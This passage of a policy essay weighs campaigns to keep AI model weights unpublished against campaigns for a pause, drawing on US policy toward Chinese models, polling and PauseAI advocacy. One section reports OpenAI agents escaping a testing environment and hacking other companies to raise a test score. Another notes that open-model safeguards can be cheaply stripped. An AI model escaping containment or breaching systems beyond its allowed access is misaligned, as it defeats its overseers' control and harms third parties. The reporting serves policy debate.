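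Kahn thought Sacks was presenting a false choice between regulation and competition. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow more rules than AI companies do under federal law. Kahn accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small restaurants do.

Sacks also wrote that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, whereas he and his allies consider it too powerful to centralise. Both could be right about the same model, in which case neither publishing the weights nor leaving them with a single developer is satisfactory. The better options are then probably outside oversight, access for vetted users and several competing developers. Amodei accepts part of Sacks's worry. He thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve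 this because running them also takes computing power.

### Meta's position, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open-source AI was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would spread the benefits and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. But on a podcast that year, he said it might not be safe to release a model openly after a significant change in what AI could do. Both statements appear in Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*.

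By July 2025 the exception had become more prominent. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In his August 2026 essay, he announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta open-sourced Muse Glimmer the same day and promised to release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

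Critics can fairly call this convenient. Models had become much more capable between 2025 and 2026, which by the reasoning of the 2024 podcast was a reason for more caution. Zuckerberg said Meta was resuming because its new AI laboratory was "up and running". That explains why Meta had something to release, but not whether the safety concerns of 2025 had gone away.

The change is smaller than it looks, though. "Some" allows Meta to withhold its strongest models, and Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. All three statements are consistent with a policy of publishing models until they become too dangerous. But Meta hasn't said when a model becomes too dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed its policy or is still applying the old one.

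The essay announces that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that he should not be the only person making these decisions, although he also describes Meta as a company its founder controls. Unless Meta publishes the criteria, people have to trust the board instead of the chief executive.

### The China framing

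In Washington, the debate about open weights became largely about China. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In their foreword, the two Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone networks kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a five-billion-dollar programme to replace it. The chairmen consider AI harder to deal with, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Nobody may then know where the model came from.

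The committees' argument about irreversibility is mostly about dependence. They worry that American businesses will come to rely on models shaped by Beijing and find them costly to replace. They also note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could leave foreign users without newer versions, though it would not affect the copies they already have.

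The committees also write that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and they describe attacks on several South Korean banks in which the hacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American open model of the same ability would have worked just as well for the hacker. Yet one of the report's main recommendations is a national initiative to build American open-weight models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The initiative makes sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese models, but unless it also limits what it publishes, it could add another strong model that is open to misuse and that nobody can recall.

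In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) praises that recommendation but finds the report vague about the specific dangers of using Chinese models. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss security problems, but he argues that this applies to any AI system. He worries more that American laboratories won't be able to compete, since their models can cost up to 30 times as much to use.

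Rivalry with China is also a standing objection to any delay. Zuckerberg writes that a policy that slows American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she argues that without one, "get ahead first" can justify putting off regulation forever. Opponents ask campaigners how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it, and a speaker who invokes China should be equally willing to give a number for how large a lead would be enough.

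### What the US government did

The administration backed away from a ban within weeks. On 4 August it told AI companies that its new testing framework would exempt open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework was voluntary, and the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, and that separate talks about the use of Chinese models were continuing.

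Chinese developers would probably have ignored a voluntary American test, so the exemption may have changed little in practice. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about irreversibility, because the government exempted models that nobody can withdraw after release, and testing before release matters most for those.

Officials then turned to making American open models more competitive. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

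In November Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan aimed to discourage the use of these models without formally restricting it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The House committees went further and called for banning Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

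| Measure | What it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order on DeepSeek, October | Use by federal civilian agencies | Issued |
| Commerce Department rule, November | Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | In force; some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Use by American companies, through publicity | Under discussion |
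| House committees' recommendations | Use in federal systems, federal contracts and critical infrastructure | Not adopted |
| Three chip bills | Sales to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |

The chip measures may do the most to delay new open models, although they don't mention weights. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late, and one source thought the new rule could push it into 2027. The effect will depend partly on whether Chinese developers can train large models on Huawei's chips instead. Amodei had recommended chip controls in July partly for this reason.

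The three chip bills would tighten these controls further, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* how the bills gained support in November from a scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign for 11 days. Huang had been the best-known advocate of open weights that summer. The scandal gave lawmakers good reason to look harder at Nvidia's chip sales, but it has no bearing on whether open models help defenders.

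Industry is still lobbying to keep open models available. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised investigations of AI companies and chip exports. None of the measures in the table would require an American developer to test a model before publishing its weights, or to withhold them if the results were bad.

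## What polls and message tests show about the public

Polls suggest that most Americans want more testing of AI models than the federal government was planning to require in late 2026, but pollsters have rarely asked them about model weights.

### Questions about "open source"

The most direct questions come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a non-profit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for AIPI in September 2023, and they opposed "open sourcing" powerful AI models by 47% to 23%, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. AIPI said it avoided the word "weights" because most people probably wouldn't know it.

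For its *AIPI Survey* in May 2024, the AI Policy Institute told 1,053 people that the code of an open-source model is public, so anyone can use and change it. It explained that supporters say openness spreads the power and benefits of AI, while opponents say bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons. It then asked, "Should we open source powerful AI models?" Only 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% didn't know. Republicans were the most opposed, by 74% to 5%.

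Unlike some pollsters, AIPI gave respondents an argument for each side. But a biological weapon is easier to picture than a fairer spread of power, and AIPI left out two other arguments for open models, low cost and privacy. It also didn't tell respondents that nobody can take back a model once it is published. The Republican figure may be out of date, because a Republican administration has since tried to make American open models more competitive.

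No good poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the American public about open weights. In July 2026, the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, wrote a letter against banning Chinese open models and paid for a YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, but the results in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) include nothing about open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction, so explaining the issue better may not be enough to produce agreement.

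### Slowing down, testing and China

Pollsters have asked much more often about AI in general than about releasing model weights. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) ran a large online survey about the pace of AI development, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers another on the same subject by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey that the firm Public First conducted for Politico just after current and former Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

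The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and polling company Verasight's self-funded *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) include questions about testing and release. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) includes a more general question about priorities.

| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594 people | How they felt about "the current pace" of AI | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
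| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September | 2,064 adults | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Whether they support a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% support, 13% oppose, 16% not sure |
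| Verasight, June | 1,690 adults | Whether the government should be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |

In a mid-September CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most preferred to slow it down, although most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

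Those two wishes conflict, and which one people favor depends on how a pollster describes the conflict. In April, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead over China, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In Politico's September poll, people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The results may differ simply because "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slow down".

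Such questions also assume that the United States leads in AI, which few Americans believe. In June only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Someone who thinks China is already ahead may interpret a question about giving up the lead differently from the person who wrote it.

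### What support for regulation leaves open

The 81% who would let the government block a risky system may not support limits on publishing weights. Verasight's respondents probably took "release" in its usual sense of a launch, such as a new chatbot appearing in an app, and may never have considered that some companies let people download the whole model.

Support for guardrails is even harder to interpret. AIPI asked voters to choose between no regulation and rules requiring developers to build in guardrails, including ones that stop people from using AI to create biological weapons. Voters preferred the rules by 78% to 8%. People can remove many of the guardrails from today's open models, so voters who want lasting guardrails may have a reason to oppose publishing the most dangerous models. But AIPI didn't mention that guardrails can be removed, and voters who knew this might instead accept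 weaker ones.

The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking about irreversibility when it polled people on whether there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 86% agreed. Its own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), points out that the question specified no mechanism, and that an off switch could mean anything from controls on chips to cutting the power to a data centre. One mechanism it lists is revoking access to a model, which a developer can't do once people have their own copies. People who want an off switch therefore have good reason to worry about open weights, but nobody has shown that they do.

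The same people may have a reason to favour open models. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 71% said big technology companies have too much power, and fewer than one in five trusted them to manage AI. Keeping weights private leaves more control with such companies. The sponsor has an obvious interest in that result, but voters can want both mandatory tests and less power for the firms that would pass them. General support for regulation doesn't show which of the two they would put first.

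### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Verasight surveyed people the week after the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether "the model" was safe, and 56% chose the option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Verasight also asked the same people about the power to block releases. Those results had no such category and split 81% to 19%. Some people probably formed their opinions on the spot.

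That doesn't mean people answer at random. When researchers at Caltech put a fictional company called Moros in a list of technology firms, only 1.8% of registered voters claimed to have heard of it. But only 31% of Verasight's respondents had heard of DeepSeek, and someone who has never thought about weights has little to go on except the question, so whoever writes it has a lot of influence over the answer.

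### Arguments and alternatives inside the question

A question that names only benefits can make a policy look more popular than it is. The technology industry group TechNet (2025) reported that 69% of voters thought a single national standard for AI was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. In AIPI's June survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The results are compatible because many people would let states act until Congress does, but supporters and opponents of overriding state laws will each quote the result that helps their case.

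The warning can also be one-sided. America's New Majority Project (2024) told people that slowing AI in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, but gave them no argument for slowing down. It then asked whether Chinese leadership or rapid AI development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More people said Chinese leadership was.

The alternatives a question offers may matter even more. In AIPI's June survey, voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory guardrails to the same ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI reads this as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Quoting either result alone would give a misleading picture of voters' views.

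When people in AIPI's 2024 survey could answer only "faster" or "slower", 83% said that AI progress should be slower. Only 50% of the same sample agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly.

### Support and priority

People can support a policy in a survey without giving anything up. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. A politician who can do only two of these things learns little from such answers about which two to choose.

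People who fear AI don't always support drastic action. In Politico's poll, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. Some of those who see a risk but don't want a pause may doubt that it would work. To measure how high a priority an issue is, a pollster has to make people choose, for example by asking which single issue would change their vote.

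### Testing a message

A poll can't show how hearing an argument affects people, because those who already know the argument may differ from everyone else in other ways. To measure that effect, researchers need a control group, as in the uplift trials, and have to assign people to it at random.

Verasight ran a small experiment of this kind in June, using a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. It told 841 people that the sponsor was Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and told another 849 only that the sponsor was "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with his name, but those differences are also too small to be sure about.

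This experiment tested a messenger, not a warning about AI, and it didn't mention irreversibility. Verasight recorded the answers immediately, so the experiment can't show how long any effect lasted.

Duration is worth measuring because opinions about AI can change quickly without any experiment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again in the summer, and found that opposition to new data centres in their area had risen from 49% to 61% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A group that had campaigned against data centres that spring could have taken credit for all 12 points, but measuring the campaign's effect would require a comparison with similar people who hadn't seen it.

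Views on regulation were steadier. The share who thought the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Messages about AI rules may therefore have to overcome fairly settled opinions, while most people probably have no settled opinion about model weights.

### An experiment on two messages

Elmore found that her slogan about weights confused people, so a useful experiment would measure comprehension as well as support. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three short texts:

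- **Release restraint:** "Some companies let anyone download their AI models. People can copy a downloaded model and remove its safety limits, and nobody can take the copies back. Companies should not publish a model that could help a beginner start a pandemic."
- **Pause:** "AI companies are building more and more powerful models. A future model could help a beginner start a pandemic, and nobody knows how to prevent that reliably. Companies should stop building more powerful models until independent experts agree that it is safe."
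- **Control:** a neutral text of the same length about how offices use AI.

Both messages mention a pandemic, so a difference between them is less likely to come from one threat being scarier than the other.

The researchers would first ask people who had read either message to explain in their own words what the speaker wanted. The consultancy Slingshot Strategies used a similar method for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), recording spoken answers from 1,087 adults. The researchers would then ask everyone whether a company can withdraw every copy of a model that people have downloaded. They would also ask those who had read a message whether the speaker would let a company build a more powerful model and keep it on its own servers. The right answer is yes if the message called for release restraint and no if it called for a pause, so this question would identify people who had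 mixed up the two demands.

Everyone would only then read a neutral description of both policies, with the best argument for and against each, and state their support for each. Asking everyone about both would show whether a warning about weights also makes people want a pause. Participants would then choose, from a list of issues including prices and health care, the one they most want their representative to work on. A month later, the researchers would repeat the questions without showing the messages again.

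To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each, or 4,700 in total. A ten-point difference would take only about 390 in each group. They would have to recruit some extra people to allow for a few dropping out before the second survey. Annenberg lost 7% of its panel in about four months.

Suppose the release-restraint message raised support by ten points, but its readers answered the question about copies no better than the control group. They would probably have reacted to the word "pandemic", and an opponent might easily win them back by telling them that the policy meant taking away their chatbot. If comprehension rose but support didn't, people would have understood the argument and remained unconvinced, and a clearer slogan would be unlikely to help.

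## Asking for closed weights or asking for a pause

Holly Elmore has campaigned for both release restraint and a pause, but was much more comfortable asking for a pause. In October 2023, a few weeks after her protest at Meta, she discussed advocacy with Rob Miles in the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted. She told him that the request to Meta had been more complex to convey than she expected, whereas "Pause AI" was broad and "not easily misinterpreted to mean something dangerous". Miles had doubts about slogans in general and this one in particular. They talked mostly about communication, but the effects of the two policies matter too, because people can easily understand a demand for the wrong policy.

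### Which one people misread

A passer-by can't understand "Meta, don't share your model weights" without knowing what weights are, how sharing them differs from launching a chatbot, and why it matters if one company stops, whereas everybody knows what a pause is. Elmore also thought people take a more general message from a sign than its exact words. From "Pause AI" they would gather that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it. The Meta protest was riskier because, while Elmore was still complaining that Llama wasn't truly open source, someone who picked up only the general message could conclude that Meta should be more open.

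People do misunderstand "pause", though. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it didn't want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. The international campaign group PauseAI answers no to the question "Do you want to ban all AI?" in its *FAQ*. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong* stresses that the pause it wants, unlike the institute's, would have no fixed length.

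Elmore had similar trouble with people who followed the debate closely. She told The Inside View that by "pause" she meant an indefinite, global halt to training models that take significantly more resources than today's, ideally under a United Nations treaty. When Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a debate about pausing, she asked him to put her under "stop" because of how he defined the categories. He also wrote about a "surgical pause", timed to start at the most useful moment, and people kept asking her why she didn't support that instead.

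These misunderstandings are about how much AI she wants to stop and for how long. They would matter a lot in a treaty, but none of them would lead someone to think that companies should speed up. So Elmore's narrow claim holds up, but the evidence for it is thin. When she spoke to Miles, she had organised only the Meta protest, so she was comparing a slogan that hostile strangers had already criticised with one she hadn't yet tried on them.

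Her next protest was one of seven around the world before the British government's AI summit. It drew less press than the one at Meta, which had an obvious opponent. She planned to protest at OpenAI next, partly to have an obvious opponent again. A campaign for a pause can therefore have the same advantage if it targets a company.

### Miles's doubts

Miles said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse. Activists' signs often struck him as too simple to be true. Elmore replied that a short statement can be less specific without being less accurate, and that people don't qualify every sentence in conversation either. She thought most versions of a pause would be good, so she could support the general idea without knowing the details.

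That is a reasonable defence of a demand. "Pause AI" may be unwise, but it doesn't describe today's models, so a harmless model can't make it look false. The same goes for "don't share your model weights". But Elmore's sentence about Meta's "fundamentally unsafe" models was a factual claim, and the missing detail made it misleading.

Miles also worried that a pause could delay useful systems. He thought most AI was broadly good and would stay so for at least a little while. With ordinary technology, companies release something, people complain about its faults, and the companies or the government fix them. If every developer had to prove first that its product had no problems, many other problems would stay unsolved for longer. Elmore asked what would happen if the early mistakes of a powerful AI were too big to correct. She wanted to pause deployment as well as development, and to make developers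 prove that AI is safe instead of leaving everyone else to prove that it is dangerous.

This is more than PauseAI asks for in writing. The group would leave almost all existing AI legal and exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Two people carrying the same "Pause AI" sign could disagree about whether a hospital may install a new chatbot.

One reader of the dialogue compared narrow AI to texting your parents when the flight to visit them is too dangerous, and wanted campaigners to be very specific about what they wanted to stop. Another replied that a company would use any exemption to pass off a powerful general system as a narrow one. A capability threshold for publishing weights has a similar weakness, since a developer that wants to publish has a reason to run weak tests. But release restraint addresses Miles's worry about delay better than a pause does,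 because it would leave closed products and most open models alone. The main losers would be people who need a powerful model on their own machines.

Elmore was happy to give many reasons for a pause, from lost jobs to human extinction. Miles preferred to give a single strong one, because critics could respond to a weak argument instead. He argued that ordinary technology gives people more of what they want, whereas artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might get more of what *it* wants. If campaigners mix this argument with complaints that would apply equally to the internet, opponents can reply that the internet turned out fine. Campaigns for a pause are especially prone to this problem because people have so many different reasons to want one.

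Partway through the conversation, Miles said he was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that *campaigning* for a pause would help, since political efforts so often backfire. By the end he was more open to advocacy, though not fully convinced, and suspected that self-described rationalists who wouldn't seriously consider it were failing by their own standards. Elmore knew a fellow organiser who was unsure about a pause but more confident about advocating one. That position can make sense if the likely result is a milder measure, such as compulsory testing, but it is riskier if a government takes the call for a pause literally. PauseAI itself expects a political compromise, and warns that a pause in one country, or a badly enforced international one, might be worse than none.

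### What a limit on weights would leave alone

PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* groups rules by the stage at which they apply: how people use a model, how a company deploys it, how the company trains it, and the chips and algorithms that make training possible. It counts a ban on open-sourcing models with dangerous capabilities as a deployment rule. PauseAI prefers deployment rules to rules for users because a few developers are easier to supervise than millions of people. But it thinks that even both kinds of rule together give little protection against existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. A company could still train a dangerous model and then lose control of it or have its weights stolen.

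In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The model was internal to OpenAI, so a rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the attack. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Closed weights helped OpenAI respond this way, because the model was still on its servers.

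Release restraint also leaves the strongest models with a few companies, and people who dislike those companies quickly notice this. In the open-weights letter published that month, Microsoft and others warned that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander asked who was leading the other side and found that nobody had admitted to it. Anthropic was the most notable company that hadn't signed, so anyone who argued for release restraint that summer was likely to sound like an Anthropic supporter.

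Asking for a pause sounds less like support for closed companies than asking for closed weights does, because a pause would also stop those companies from building stronger models. It could still help them if it kept competitors from catching up. Whether it would depends largely on where governments set the limit.

### What a pause would leave alone

A pause would cover future models, open and closed, but it could not recall Kimi K3 or any other model that people have downloaded. A pause only on training would also let developers release the weights of models they had already trained, and they might have more reason to do so if they could not train new ones.

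Suppose governments agreed to ban building any model more capable than today's best closed ones. Developers of open models could still work up to that limit. They are about three months behind on a general capability index, so at their current pace they would reach it in roughly that time. The best models would be no more powerful than before, but defenders would lose the head start they get from having the closed ones first. This kind of pause would therefore also need a rule on releasing weights.

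PauseAI's own proposal also restricts release. PauseAI (2024) wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty setting up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve large training runs, and developers could deploy a model only if independent testers found no dangerous capabilities. Unless safety can be guaranteed, the treaty would forbid training a general model that has more than a trillion weights, uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A campaigner who supports this proposal is therefore asking for release restraint as well as a pause, though a listener is unlikely to realize that from the slogan.

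These limits are out of date. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, so the treaty would forbid companies from training models of a size that people already have at home or in the office. The treaty could still prevent more powerful models, but the published ones would make it harder to enforce.

Inspectors can look for a large training run because it takes enormous numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and a purpose-built data centre. Improving a finished model takes much less. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains by training GLM-5.2's base model further. During a pause, a well-funded group could attempt the same with any strong model it had downloaded. PauseAI also wants to halt relevant improvements in algorithms, but admits this is harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. *AI breakout time* says an effective pause would also require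 monitoring the chips already sold. Officials can trace a $400 million purchase, such as a machine for making advanced chips, far more easily than a $40,000 one.

The problem gets worse as falling costs let more groups train models, which MIRI warned about in 2024. To prepare, PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms and, if necessary, progress in computer chips. It says governments could enforce the publication ban much as they enforce bans on illegal pornography. Such measures would restrict openness far more than a rule against publishing a few dangerous models. Someone who supports a pause because it sounds temporary and simple may not support these measures.

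| | Release restraint | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must not do | Publish weights above a capability threshold | Train models above a stated limit |
| Effect on closed models | Companies keep building stronger ones | Companies keep existing ones but stop building stronger ones |
| Effect on weights already published | None | None |
| When outsiders can notice a breach | Once the weights are online | During training, if they monitor chips and power |
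| How it ends | Developers publish the weights they withheld | Developers resume training, perhaps with much better chips |
| Likely misunderstanding | The speaker trusts closed companies | The speaker wants to ban all AI |

A single developer could defeat either policy. If it publishes a dangerous model's weights, the breach is public but can't be undone. If it secretly trains a forbidden model, inspectors may need months to find out, but they might still stop it before training is finished. Even if they are too late, no one else has the model as long as the developer keeps the weights private. Both policies also need China's cooperation. PauseAI argues that China would want a treaty that reliably stopped other countries as well, which is plausible but untested.

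### Ending a pause

Governments can lift a pause whenever they like, but they can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. The option value argument therefore gives one reason for a pause, which governments can end if people later learn it was a mistake. But ending it would not fully restore the earlier situation.

PauseAI says the computing power available for a given price doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If companies were then suddenly allowed to use it all, AI abilities could make a large and unpredictable jump. *We're not ready* describes a similar danger if a temporary ban covers large training runs but not better algorithms, later training or the building of more chips. PauseAI takes the problem seriously, but says there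 are strong arguments against such a jump. It would also pause relevant hardware improvements.

A government could lift a limit on releasing weights more gradually, by allowing one model at a time and watching how people used it. Each release would be permanent, but the government could tighten the rule again before the next one.

A pause might also never end. PauseAI wants development to resume when developers can build provably safe AI under democratic control, but it accepts that this may be impossible, in which case it would never allow such systems to be trained. Elmore told The Inside View that if fifty years of pausing brought no progress on safety, the case for stopping altogether would be clearer. That position is defensible if the alternative is extinction, but "pause" suggests a temporary stop, and an opponent could rightly point out that it might be permanent. Campaigners can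 avoid surprising people by saying "until it's safe", as Elmore often did, and by admitting that nobody knows whether AI will ever be safe enough to resume.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

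Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found his own company. On the first day, only about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed, according to a count quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

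The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. They didn't ask anyone to pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made clear. Zvi thought this was why so many had signed. People could agree to prepare without agreeing that it was time to act, and "pacing" doesn't have the associations of "pause" or "shutdown".

News coverage didn't always preserve the distinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the employees wanted tools to slow down if it ever became necessary. But CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up. Elmore's critics had blamed her wording for the confusion in 2023, but these employees were among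 the best-informed people in the industry and had chosen their words with great care. Some simplification is probably unavoidable, so campaigners should check that they can accept the simplified version.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too soft. He objected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present troubles, such as models that escape from tests, whereas the signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the signatures justified it. The dispute about the word "unsafe" before the Meta protest was similar, but the stronger reading of "unsafe" was false of the models in question, while many signatories believe the stronger reading of "emerging risks". The ambiguity understates their fears, which is less likely to embarrass them later but may make the problem look easier to solve.

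PauseAI's position is closer to the signatories' than their different terms suggest. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* concedes that no such button exists yet and sets out to work on one. PauseAI wants governments to press the button as soon as possible, while the signatories want to have it ready. By September, the idea of pacing had spread to politics. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to work together to slow down, without asking Washington to go first.

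### Whether the two demands help each other

"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't mention open weights, which made it easier for people on both sides of that dispute to sign. OpenAI supported both of July's letters. Meta had signed the one on open weights, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the one on pacing. Amodei signed the pacing statement a day after Anthropic published his assurance that he didn't want to ban open models as a category. These positions are consistent, because a person can want open models now and a way to slow the strongest ones later.

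But each strong open model could make pacing harder. The signatories fear that AI will speed up AI research, and anyone with enough chips can use an open model for that. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a very small model built on its own architecture. That is much less than automating a laboratory, but a later open model might do much more, and an agreement among a few companies wouldn't bind the people running it. If the tools for pacing take years to build, supporters of a pause have a reason to care which weights developers publish in the meantime.

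A pause that included China would in turn help the campaign for closed weights. It would stop Moonshot and its rivals from training the next models they might otherwise publish, so campaigners would have fewer releases to argue about.

The two demands may weaken each other when people hear them together. Asking a company to keep the weights on its servers implies that it can safely keep a dangerous model, while asking for a pause implies that it shouldn't build one. Someone who accepts the first demand may think that keeping the weights private solves the problem. People who fear an AI takeover also disagree about open releases. Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that open models can reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Someone with his priorities could want to slow the leading companies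 and still be reluctant to oppose open releases.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's leaders argue that a social movement could make efforts to govern AI much more likely to succeed. The group's guide for spokespeople, *Core messaging and talking points*, deliberately covers only some of its positions. That suits a street campaign if the spokespeople can also answer questions about the rest. They are most likely to be asked whether a pause would apply to open models. It would apply to new ones but couldn't retrieve those already released.

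A campaigner protesting against a particular release has to talk about weights, because a pause wouldn't cover a model the company has already built. This raises the awkward question of whether it would be fine for OpenAI or Anthropic to build the same model and keep the weights private. A campaigner who also wants a pause could say that the model would still be dangerous, but the company could at least switch it off. One who wants only closed weights should say so, or listeners will reasonably suspect that the real aim is a pause.

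## Whether to campaign before a first disaster

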